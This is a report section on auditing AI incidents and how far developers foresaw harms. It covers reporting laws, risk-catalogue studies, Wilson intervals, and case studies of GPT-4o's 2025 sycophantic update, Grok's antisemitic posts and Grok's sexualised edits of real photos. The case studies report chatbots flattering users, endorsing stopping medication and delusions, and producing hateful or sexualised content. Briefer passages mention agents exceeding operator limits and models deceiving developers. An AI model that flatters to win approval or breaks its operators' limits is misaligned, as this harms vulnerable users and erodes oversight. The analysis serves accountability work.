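The number of recorded harms can increase even as AI becomes safer per use. If people use AI three times as much, each use becomes half as dangerous, and the share of harms recorded doubles from 1% to 2%, the number of recorded harms triples (3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3). Developers rarely publish the usage figures needed to separate these effects. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that only compares news about incidents with other news about AI.

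Mengesha and colleagues make questions answerable by putting them in a fixed form: how many harms of a given kind occur in a given period among a group with a given exposure? They then estimate the harm and the exposure separately. If the plausible range for either spans more than a factor of 100, they recommend giving no estimate.

Their own example shows how unreliable the counts can be. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in the United States in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, with one case each, and 12 entries for 2025, which they estimated to contain between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Of those 12, six described individuals, three reported safety tests, and three covered many cases at once, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Much of the apparent increase may therefore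 reflect what companies and researchers chose to publish that year.

The opposite problem is that one event can have several reports. By September 2026 the AI Incident Database had numbered its reports up to 7,977 and its incidents up to 1,697, which suggests an average of more than four reports per incident. An auditor who counts reports will give the most famous cases the most weight. A table with one row per event is better, with separate columns for the number of victims and the number of reports. The report count can also be used later to test whether publicity affects what developers repair.

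Repeated failures are harder to count. If a model gives the same wrong dose to 50 parents, that could be one incident or 50, and Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's unsolved problems. One row seems right for a study of foresight, because the developer either anticipated that failure or didn't, but a study of severity should count all 50 victims.

Merging duplicates does not add the harms that never reached the news. Mengesha and colleagues warn that databases built from news contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or widely spread harms. For example, a gradual loss of skill through relying on a chatbot is harder to report than a deepfake of a politician because it has no specific date, victim or picture. People also hide some harms, such as forbidden use of AI at work or university, and a person in a mental health crisis may never tell anyone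 what a chatbot said.

The foreseen share is the number of foreseen harms divided by the total number of harms in the sample, so it does not require usage figures. It does require a sample that reflects how common each kind of harm is. Suppose developers foresaw 80% of deepfake harms but only 30% of harms from emotional dependence. If deepfakes make up 90% of the sample and emotional dependence the other 10%, the foreseen share is 75%. If the two kinds are equally common in reality, it should be 55%. Nobody knows the true mix, so an auditor should publish the share for each kind of harm and each source as well as the total.

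### Legal duties to report incidents

Mandatory reports could fill some of these gaps, but the main reporting requirements in Europe and the United States are narrow, and New York's has not yet taken effect.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | High-risk rules postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
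| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | In force |
| California, Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Frontier developers | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force |
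| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Same definition as California | 72 hours | From 2027 |

California's clause on deception applies only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Unlike the EU definition, the clause covers a danger before anybody is hurt. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives the maximum penalties as $1 million in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York.

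Developers may also report incidents when they don't clearly have to. In September 2026 the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about agents that had taken over a dormant German wiki. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the event met the legal definition, since nobody died and critical infrastructure kept running. Hennis suggests that the EU code of practice made filing easier, because signatories recognise that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The code also asks signatories to take near misses, which the Act never mentions, into account when they reassess risks.

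The United States has no general federal law requiring AI developers to report dangerous behaviour, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). Securities and data-breach rules cover some cases, but a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to tell the public if no data leaked and no investor or consumer was harmed. In October 2026 three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and breaks through its operator's limits. Hoefer explains that such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, and that the guidance also sets up channels for reporting near misses.

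Auditors will see little of this. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU Act gives no authority a mandate to combine or publish the reports, and that neither state law requires public disclosure. Ordinary harms also fall outside the state definitions. A suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot might qualify in the EU, which counts indirect causes, but probably not in California, where a death counts only if it involves the model's weights, loss of control or a catastrophe.

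Open models leave an even larger gap because anyone can download one and run it privately, where its developer can't see what happens. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could drive a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads from device to device. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite this work in criticising New York's law, which applies to models based on how much money and computing power went into training them. They argue that an agent's danger depends more on how independently it acts, where people use it and which tools it controls. They want reporting duties to extend along the whole supply chain. Currently, a company that builds an agent on someone else's model has no such duty under Article 55, which covers providers but not deployers. It may have one under Article 73 if the agent does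 high-risk work such as screening job applicants, but only once the postponed rules apply.

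## Estimating what share of harms was foreseen

An auditor who has graded a list of harms can calculate the foreseen share with one division. Nobody seems to have published that figure for frontier system cards. The closest studies compare broad kinds of risk or use documents that companies wrote for investors, and their results show that the answer depends strongly on the method.

### The AI Model Risk Catalog

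Rao and colleagues asked whether the people who build AI models worry about the harms that later make the news. In July 2024 they searched all 461,181 model cards then on Hugging Face for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar subjects. Of the 64,116 cards that had such sections, only 9,668 contained anything substantive. Those 9,668 cards included 37,401 mentions of a risk, almost four per card.

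GPT-4o extracted the risks by checking whether each section discussed any, splitting the text into separate risks, and writing each one as a short phrase starting with a verb, such as "underperforms on non-English languages". The researchers then removed duplicates, first with software that compares wording and meaning and then by hand. This left 2,863 distinct risks, which make up the public catalogue.

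GPT-4o also assigned each risk to one of seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of 967 risks from 43 academic and industry frameworks. It classified each risk three times, and a category counted only if it came up at least twice. The researchers used the same procedure to classify the 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of January 2025.

GPT-4o's categories matched human ones 84% of the time on a sample of developers' risks and 83% of the time on the MIT collection. Its most common error in the MIT collection was wrongly categorizing risks as malicious use, which it did 32 times. A final review by hand found fewer than 1% of the catalogue's risks in the wrong category. The true share is probably higher, since reviewers who can see an answer tend to accept it. Still, errors on this scale are too small to explain the biggest gap in the results.

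| Category | Developers' mentions | Incidents | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | 27% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% | 10% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% | 4% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | About 1% | 4% | About 1% |
| Human-computer interaction, such as overreliance | 0.6% | 2% | 0.6% |
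| Total | 100% | 100% | About 70% |

The gap is widest for malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of incidents. Rao and colleagues call this a blind spot and think it arises because human behaviour is hard to predict. Part of the gap may exist simply because someone who uploads a model for sorting photographs has little reason to warn about fraud.

Academic researchers came closer on malicious use, which accounts for 17% of the risks in the MIT collection. They gave far more attention than developers did to socioeconomic and environmental harm (18%), privacy and security (12%), and overreliance and loss of human agency (7%).

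Rao and colleagues also compared their cards with a snapshot of Hugging Face from October 2022.

| | October 2022 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Model cards | 32,111 | 461,181 |
| Cards with a risk section | 5,546 (17%) | 64,116 (14%) |
| Cards with substantive risk information | 4,179 (13%) | 9,668 (2%) |
| Cards left after removing copied risk sections | 322 (1%) | 2,672 (0.6%) |
| Average length of those sections | 883 characters | 760 characters |

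The site grew much faster than the number of people writing about risks. Rao and colleagues suspect that many newer models are adapted from older ones and reuse their risk sections. Unfilled templates are also a large factor, as 52,983 of the 2024 cards had one.

The developers who did write about risks changed their emphasis. Malicious use, the category they had most neglected, rose from only about 1% to 4%. Privacy and security grew sixfold to 3%, while misinformation fell to about a third of its former share. Discrimination overtook system failures as the most common category. Rao and colleagues link the growth in misuse and privacy warnings to the spread of models that handle images as well as text.

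### Why the overlap is not a foreseen share

The last column of the comparison with incidents is this report's own calculation of how much the distributions of developers' mentions and incidents overlap. It is the sum of the smaller of the two percentages in each category. The overlap ranges from 0%, when the distributions have no category in common, to 100%, when they are identical. An overlap of 70% means 30% of developers' mentions would have to move to other categories to match the incidents.

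The 70% overlap measures how similarly the named risks and the incidents are distributed across categories, not the share of harms that developers foresaw. Developers named at least one risk in every category, so if naming a category counts as foreseeing the incidents in it, they foresaw 100% of them. The share of specific events they foresaw is unknown, because Rao and colleagues did not compare each incident with the card of the model involved.

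The overlap proves little, because an invented card with one vague line for each of the seven categories would also reach 70%. Each line would make up 14.3% of the list, so the overlap with the incidents would be 14.3% for each of the three largest categories, plus the full 13%, 8%, 4% and 2% for the others. Writing this list requires no knowledge of any model, yet it matches the incidents as well as the combined warnings of thousands of developers.

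In December 2018 a machine in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. The incident falls under system failures, a category developers mention often. But many of those mentions concern things unrelated to warehouse robots, such as how a model handles compressed images.

Even a relevant warning may be too vague to help. The developer of one text-to-video model listed the risk "outputs realistic faces". That might cover the deepfake videos that scammers used to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada, but it would also cover many other events. A coder could rate it no higher than "named in general".

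The overlap also depends on the mix of incidents. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies the same incident database, attributes 35% of all incidents to malicious actors, but 57% of the 2025 incidents. TIME reports that misinformation and discrimination cases fell that year, while cases of harmful relationships between people and chatbots rose. If developers' warnings had stayed as they were in 2024, their overlap with the 2025 incidents could not exceed 47%, with four points from malicious use and at most 43 from everything else. The overlap would have fallen sharply even if no developer had become worse at predicting what its own model would do.

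The catalogue is at best indirect evidence about frontier models. Most of the cards come from small developers and hobbyists, while the incidents involve all kinds of AI, including robots and image search, and many happened years before anyone wrote the cards. It is also unclear how much copied text affects the results, because Rao and colleagues say they counted all 37,401 mentions, including repeats, but give the same figures of 44% and 37% when describing the catalogue, from which they had removed the repeats.

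### Matching incidents one by one

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to match frontier system cards with later incidents one by one. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but it uses listed companies' stock-market filings instead of system cards.

The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026 and identified the companies that had provided or used each AI system. They then checked what those companies had told investors about AI risks before the harm began, using the latest annual report and any quarterly updates. They could do this for 1,901 incidents. Claude models did most of the coding, and on 100 incidents the main model's agreement with a human coder had a kappa of 0.92.

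A company got credit for foreseeing a harm if it had already mentioned that type of risk, from a list of 24 types. In November 2024, for example, a student asked Google's Gemini chatbot for help with homework, and it told the student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had listed "harmful content" among its AI risks that January, so this counts as a match. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet had disclosed no risk of that type.

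By this standard, companies had disclosed the risk before 45% of the incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues also tried looser standards, and their counts give the following shares:

| What counted as a match | Incidents with a match beforehand | Share of 1,901 |
|---|---|---|
| The same one of 24 risk types | 852 | 45% |
| The same one of seven broad categories | 1,004 | 53% |
| Any harm from AI | 1,352 | 71% |

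Even the strictest standard in the table counts some incidents as foreseen when the company had given only a general warning. Two language models rechecked 94 of the matched incidents against the filings. For 46 of them, the first model found a passage describing the harm for the same kind of system or use. For 43, it found only a general sentence, such as Microsoft's "AI algorithms may be flawed", and for the other five, no real match. If the same proportions hold for all the matches, companies had given a specific warning before only about 22% of all the incidents. More than half of the specific passages came from Tesla, which had long warned investors about crashes involving its driver-assistance system.

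Foresight also varied greatly by the kind of harm. Companies had disclosed the risk before 62% of system failures, but before only 1% of "social system harms", such as disinformation, damage to the news media and concentration of power. The gap could arise because the companies involved in system failures disclose more risks of every kind. To test this, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year 1,000 times. The shares then averaged 54% and 29%, so differences between companies explain some of the gap, but far from all of it.

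The overall share was 45% in both the real and the shuffled data. The shuffle could hardly change this share, because each company kept the same set of risk types and its disclosures changed little within a year. The match therefore doesn't mean that companies' warnings were no better than chance.

Filings are a poor substitute for system cards because a company may foresee a harm to the public but leave it out if it would not matter to investors. When the warehouse machine punctured the can of bear repellent, Amazon's latest annual report listed no AI harms, but the company's safety staff may still have thought about such accidents.

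The sample also represents frontier AI poorly. It leaves out private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, although OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Malicious use accounts for 43% of the 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 in the analysis, largely because reports of misuse often don't identify whose AI system was used.

### What a study of system cards would need

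An auditor who repeated this work with system cards would first have to find the right card for each incident. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that seven publish numerical safety results and six compare results across successive versions. But it found no public mechanism that ties those results to the model a customer is using. Google's cloud service, for instance, offers a model name that always points to the latest stable version of Gemini. If an incident report gives only that name, the auditor may have to work out the version from the date.

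It can also be unclear whose foresight to grade. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 incidents involving children and found that harm coincided more often with misuse, poor governance and the circumstances of use than with defects in the model. Their coders agreed only moderately on these causes, so the finding is tentative. At a school near Baltimore, for example, a weapons detector mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The developer could have predicted false alarms. But this one became dangerous because nobody had to confirm it before armed police responded, and a card for the detector might not cover that. An auditor could grade the developer on the false alarm and the school on its response.

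Software could speed up the search for matching passages. In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) built a system that ranks 2,034 past incidents by relevance to a new product, so that the product's designers can learn from them. A similar system could rank a card's passages by relevance to an incident, and human coders could then grade the highest-ranked passages.

### Calculating the share and its uncertainty

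The foreseen share always refers to a minimum grade:

foreseen share = harms that reached the stated grade or a higher one ÷ all harms in the sample

In an invented example, an auditor draws 20 harms at random from a list of those caused by one developer's models. Coders grade six as unnamed in the pre-release risk assessments, seven as named only in general terms, four as specified for the model involved, two as tested and one as forecast with a rate.

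| Minimum grade | Harms | Foreseen share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named in general | 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| Specified for this model | 7 of 20 | 35% | 18% to 57% |
| Tested | 3 of 20 | 15% | 5% to 36% |
| Forecast with a rate | 1 of 20 | 5% | 1% to 24% |

The developer could truthfully claim that 70% of harms were foreseen while a critic truthfully put the share at 15%, so a published figure can't be interpreted without its grade.

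The last column gives Wilson intervals, which show how far the result might be off because the auditor happened to draw these 20 harms and not others. If *p* is the share in the sample, *n* is the number of harms and *z* is 1.96, the two ends of the interval are:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 14 of 20, this comes to 0.668 ± 0.187, or about 48% to 85%. If the auditor drew many such samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share for the whole list. The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable when p is near 0 or 1. If the developer had foreseen all 20 harms, it would give an interval from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval would run from 84% to 100%.

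If a developer foresaw 14 of 20 harms, the sample is too small to tell whether it foresees half of all harms or four in five. If it foresaw 140 of 200, the share is still 70%, but the interval narrows to between 63% and 76%.

The interval accounts only for chance in which harms were sampled, not for harms missing from the list or disagreement between coders. If the coders disagree about three of the 14 foreseen harms, the auditor should also publish the stricter result of 11 in 20, or 55%. The interval will also be too narrow if many of the harms involve the same model, because one sentence in that model's card could determine how all of them are graded.

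In large samples, these other problems matter more than chance. In the study of company filings, 852 of 1,901 incidents (45%) were matches, with a Wilson interval of only about 43% to 47%. Replacing the 24 risk types with a single category for all AI harms raised the share to 71%.

The estimate also depends on how incidents are dated. Allmendinger and colleagues used the date the harm began wherever they could. When they instead used the date in the incident database for every case, another 106 incidents counted as disclosed in advance, because the companies had filed their warnings after the harm began but before the database date.

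### Prevented harms and false alarms

A sample of harms that occurred can only fill the middle column of this table:

| | The harm occurred | The harm did not occur |
|---|---|---|
| The developer named it | Foreseen | Prevented, still to come or a false alarm |
| The developer did not name it | Missed | Never comes up |

Leaving out prevented harms can make a careful developer look worse. If a release without safeguards would cause 14 harms and the developer has named ten of them, the foreseen share is 71%. If safeguards prevent six of the ten named harms, eight harms still occur. The developer named only four of those, so its share falls to 50%. When a developer withholds a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, there are no harms from its release to count.

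Auditors can partly correct for this by listing prevented harms separately. There is a good case for listing a harm if a test revealed the problem, the developer added a safeguard, and the problem no longer appeared in a second test. The best jailbreak that OpenAI's automatic search found in GPT-5.6 meets this standard, since it stopped working once OpenAI changed the safeguards. Auditors can only guess whether a real attacker would have found the same jailbreak and harmed someone with it, so they shouldn't add such cases to the foreseen share.

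Named harms that have not occurred are harder to judge. Socioeconomic and environmental harms make up 18% of the risks in the MIT collection but only 4% of recorded incidents. Rao and colleagues see this gap as a sign that researchers are looking ahead, because such harms develop slowly and seldom reach the news. They may be right, but the figures would look the same if researchers had exaggerated these risks.

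The absence of a rare harm over a few years is weak evidence of whether a risk assessment was accurate. If a developer correctly estimates a 1% chance of a disaster each year, there is still a 95% chance that none will happen in the first five years (0.99⁵).

Some harms have also occurred that no one has recorded yet. Among incidents for which Allmendinger and colleagues knew both dates, the median gap between the start of the harm and the database date was 117 days, and for a quarter of them it exceeded 485 days. An auditor who stops collecting incidents a year after a release would therefore mistake some correct warnings for false alarms.

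It is safer to treat a named harm as an open question until there is better evidence than a lack of reports. For common behaviour, a developer can get that evidence by searching a large sample of real conversations after release. This works best if the developer published an expected rate beforehand, as *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) recommends for system cards. For a rare catastrophe, the question may stay open for as long as people use the model.

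## Tracing harms that testing missed

To learn why a developer missed a harm, an auditor has to work backwards through the release review. The auditor first describes the behaviour and finds the change that introduced it. For each check the model passed, the auditor then asks whether the behaviour could have appeared, whether anyone would have recorded it, and whether the result could have stopped the release.

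Developers rarely publish enough to answer these questions. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update of April 2025 is an exception.

### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024, and OpenAI had updated its personality and helpfulness several times before the April 2025 update. That update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them to win their approval. OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

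Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples that users reported. The model praised a plan to sell "shit on a stick". When a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, the model replied that it was proud of them. Another user reported that after an hour of conversation it insisted they were a messenger from God. Nobody seems to have counted how many people acted on such answers.

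OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Staff watched early use over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before any conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

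### How ratings became a reward

OpenAI makes such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals, each with its own weight, measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful.

The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

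In an invented example of how this can happen, the main signal scores an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' ratings put the honest answer at 0.5 and the flattering one at 0.9.

| Weight of users' ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Training favours the honest answer when the ratings make up less than a third of the total weight and the flattering answer when they make up more, even though the individual scores stay the same. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

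The update also changed the model's memory of users and the freshness of its data. OpenAI often tests such adjustments separately before combining them, and each of these had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combination caused the problem, but there may have been another cause. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as saying that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

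### Why each check passed it

| Check | Result | Why it did not stop the update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Generally good | None of them tracked sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Passed | The blocking ones mostly concerned malicious users |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some felt the model was "slightly off" | OpenAI gave more weight to the trial |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it | It did not measure sycophancy in enough detail |

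One weakness of the trial was that OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings both as a reward in training and as one of the measures in its trials. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups will do well on that measure regardless of how it earns them.

Other measures had a similar problem. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes a candidate version known inside OpenAI as HH. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. Those results could mean HH was more useful or that it flattered people more.

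Only the expert testers noticed anything, and accounts differ on how much. OpenAI wrote that they had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, which would mean its staff had a vague suspicion and no test to confirm it. But The Decoder, summarising the same New York Times investigation, reports that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, which would mean management overruled them. In both accounts, OpenAI gave more weight to the ratings and usage figures. It has since said that launching was the wrong decision.

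### Grading the case

The harm seems to have been that the model flattered people who came to it with personal problems and encouraged their harmful beliefs or plans.

OpenAI had publicly named sycophancy as a general risk. It published no system card for the update, but its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, included the rule "don't be sycophantic". OpenAI had almost certainly thought of the behaviour when it wrote this rule, but the rule isn't a prediction that GPT-4o would break it.

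OpenAI staff had discussed the risks of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". Those discussions may merit the grade "specified" because they concerned this model, but OpenAI has not published them and they may have been vague. Some OpenAI researchers were also studying how the model mirrored users and how people came to rely on it emotionally. None of that work had become part of the release process. The case would reach "tested" only if The Decoder's account is correct, because the experts' conversations would then count as a test that found the problem.

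Outside researchers had come close to predicting the cause. Georgetown Law describes a 2023 study in which Anthropic used 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that only volcanic activity forms mountains. Models trained to predict human preferences often favoured a well-written answer that confirmed the misconception over a more accurate one. The study did not concern GPT-4o, so on the five-grade scale it counts only as a general warning of the risk, but it was still a good reason to be careful about rewarding a model for users' approval.

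OpenAI foresaw the model's flattery better than how people would be using ChatGPT. That use matters because flattery does more damage when someone is deciding whether to stop taking medication than when they want an opinion on a poem. OpenAI said afterwards that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus.

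### Whether a test would have caught it

OpenAI wrote that "we can't predict every issue" and that real use helps it spot subtle problems such as changes in tone. This is true in general but a poor defence here, because OpenAI knew sycophancy was a risk and had a rule against it. Georgetown Law also points to two sets of test questions on sycophancy that anyone could download. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, argues in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy".

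Adler also asks what such tests would have shown. One widely used test combines a factual question with a wrong hint. It asks which element sodium bicarbonate contains besides sodium, carbon and oxygen, and the user suggests nitrogen instead of the right answer, hydrogen. A model could correct that error and still congratulate someone for giving up their medication, so a good score could have been falsely reassuring.

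A bad score might not have stopped the release either. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, uses this test. Its *Grok 4 Model Card* (August 2025) reported a sycophancy rate of 0.07. Three months later, its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reported 0.19 for the version that reasons before answering and 0.23 for the one that doesn't. xAI had set no limit for sycophancy, and it released both versions. Its only numerical limit for tendencies of this kind was a dishonesty rate below 0.5 on a test called MASK, on which the two versions scored 0.49 and 0.46. AI Lab Watch considered that limit badly inadequate in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*.

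For GPT-4o, a more useful test would have sent the old and new versions the same messages from people in distress or about to do something rash, and compared how often each version encouraged them. This would probably have revealed the problem, because the change was large enough for users to notice within days. OpenAI would also have needed to decide beforehand how large an increase would be unacceptable.

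### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok has a public account on the social network X, where it answers users' posts. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated code that affected this account. The Grok team later said the update had accidentally restored old instructions, which changed how Grok interpreted people's posts. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot. Burke (2025), in *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal*, describes posts by Grok that included praise for Adolf Hitler. Elon Musk, xAI's founder, explained the behavior somewhat differently, saying Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts.

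xAI had not yet published a model card for any version of Grok, so there was little published risk assessment to grade. Nolan (2025) found in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI also released Grok 4 that month without a model card, though it said it had run internal evaluations. The company's acceptable use policy (xAI, 2025) covered fraud, weapons and the sexualisation of children but had no clause on hate speech, so xAI's public documents did not name the harm.

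The problem was already known, though. In 2016 Microsoft shut down Tay, a chatbot on Twitter (now X), within a day of launch because it was posting racist messages and praising Hitler.

xAI did publish Grok's system prompts, which ought to have helped outsiders. Over the 4 July weekend it had added an instruction not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. Many people blamed that line. But Willison (2025) notes that the instructions xAI itself blamed were different ones, missing from the published prompts. Anyone who had studied those prompts for risks would have been reading an incomplete set.

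Willison also passes on an objection from the programmer Ian Bicking, who doubts that the instructions fully explain the behavior, because a small change to the system prompt does not make other companies' models produce Nazi rhetoric. If he is right, xAI's training was also at fault. This is plausible, but confirming it would require testing the same instructions on several models.

After the posts appeared, xAI said it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). This suggests that xAI had not been filtering Grok's posts effectively before then. The company also thanked X's users for helping it identify problems quickly, which means much of the testing took place in public.

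xAI published the Grok 4 model card six weeks later. It had measured political bias with pairs of questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and the reverse, but it reported no test for hate speech. Its main safeguard against bias and deception was instructions in the system prompt. Faulty instructions had caused the trouble in July, so a score obtained with the right ones is weak evidence of how the model will behave when they change.

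### Grok's sexualised images

In December 2025 (on the 29th, according to Holyrood), xAI added its image-editing tools to X, letting anyone with an account ask Grok to alter a photograph. Two days later Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and large numbers of users began asking Grok to undress women and children in real photographs. Grok posted the results publicly.

In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. They used two AI models to classify 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. By their conservative estimate, at least 41% of the total, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, examined a random sample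 of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It classed 65% as sexualised, including 101 images of children, which implies about three million sexualised images overall, about 23,000 of them of children. Its definition included people in swimwear, so some of the three million may have been fairly mild.

On 8 January X restricted the feature to paying users. On 14 January xAI said it had blocked Grok's account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing (Bloomberg, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People*, 2026). Conger and colleagues found that Grok's separate app and website still let users make sexual content in private.

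xAI had named this kind of harm in advance. Its policy of January 2025 prohibited pornographic depictions of people's likenesses and the sexualisation of children. In the Grok 4.1 card, published six weeks before the feature, it listed child sexual abuse material among the requests that its filters reject. But it reported results for those filters only on biology and chemistry, where they missed 3% and 0% of direct requests. The card contains no test of editing photographs.

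The EU's Digital Services Act separately required X, as a very large platform, to identify and reduce the risks that its services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, examined X's three annual risk reports and found no assessment of Grok in any of them. One report called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes that the reports should have covered Grok either as part of X or, if it is a separate service as X may argue, as a related system. The European Commission announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that it would examine whether X had assessed Grok's functions before deploying them.

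Public documents support a grade of "named in general", with a note that X had ranked the risk low. The current policy, which appears under the name SpaceXSI, explicitly forbids "undressing or nudifying real persons", but the January 2025 version lacks that wording, so the later ban can't raise the grade.

Warnings inside the companies seem to have been much more specific. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin interviewed more than half a dozen former employees for *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. Two people said that X's safety teams had repeatedly told management that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. One person who worked on Grok's image generator had often seen requests to undress people since the spring of 2025, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. In June, a post on X about such requests got more than 27 million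 views.

X's existing defences also did not suit the new danger. X typically looked for child sexual abuse material by comparing uploads with a database of known illegal images, which would not contain a newly edited photograph. For most of 2025, xAI's own safety team had two or three members. Most of this comes from anonymous sources, and neither company responded to the reporters' detailed questions. If the reporting is accurate, the internal grade is "specified for this model", and staff had also seen the behaviour in use.

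Musk said in January that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal, and that "adversarial hacking" of its prompts might sometimes have unexpected results, but plain requests had been enough. In its safety framework, dated the day after the feature's launch, xAI (2025) made the more general defence that AI models have too many uses for a developer to anticipate them all. It also described public scrutiny of Grok on X as a way of finding risks faster. That has some merit for unfamiliar dangers, but by December the public had been pointing out this one for six months.

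### Four causes of missed harms

Testing can miss a harm for several reasons, each with its own remedy. If nobody imagined the harm, the developer has to search more widely for risks. If staff imagined it but did not test for it, they need to write the test. If they tested in the wrong conditions, the test has to match real use more closely. If the harm came from a change that seemed too small for full review, the developer needs a stricter rule about which changes get a full review.

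| Cause | GPT-4o's flattery | Grok's antisemitic posts | Grok's sexualised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not imagined | No | Very unlikely | No |
| Imagined but not tested | Yes | Probably: xAI reported no test for hate speech | Probably: xAI reported no test of photo editing |
| Tested in the wrong conditions | Partly: the trial rewarded flattery | Unknown | Partly: xAI tested written requests |
| Change considered too small | Partly: OpenAI expected a subtle change | Probably: a code update changed Grok's instructions | No: this was a major feature |

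The best-supported explanation is that a developer imagined a harm but did not test for it, because OpenAI admits that this happened with GPT-4o's sycophancy. OpenAI concluded afterwards that there is no such thing as a small launch, but the size of the change mattered less in this case. A fuller review would probably have passed the update too, since OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before release. Grok's antisemitic posts are a better example of a small change with large effects, although xAI has not said what review the code received.

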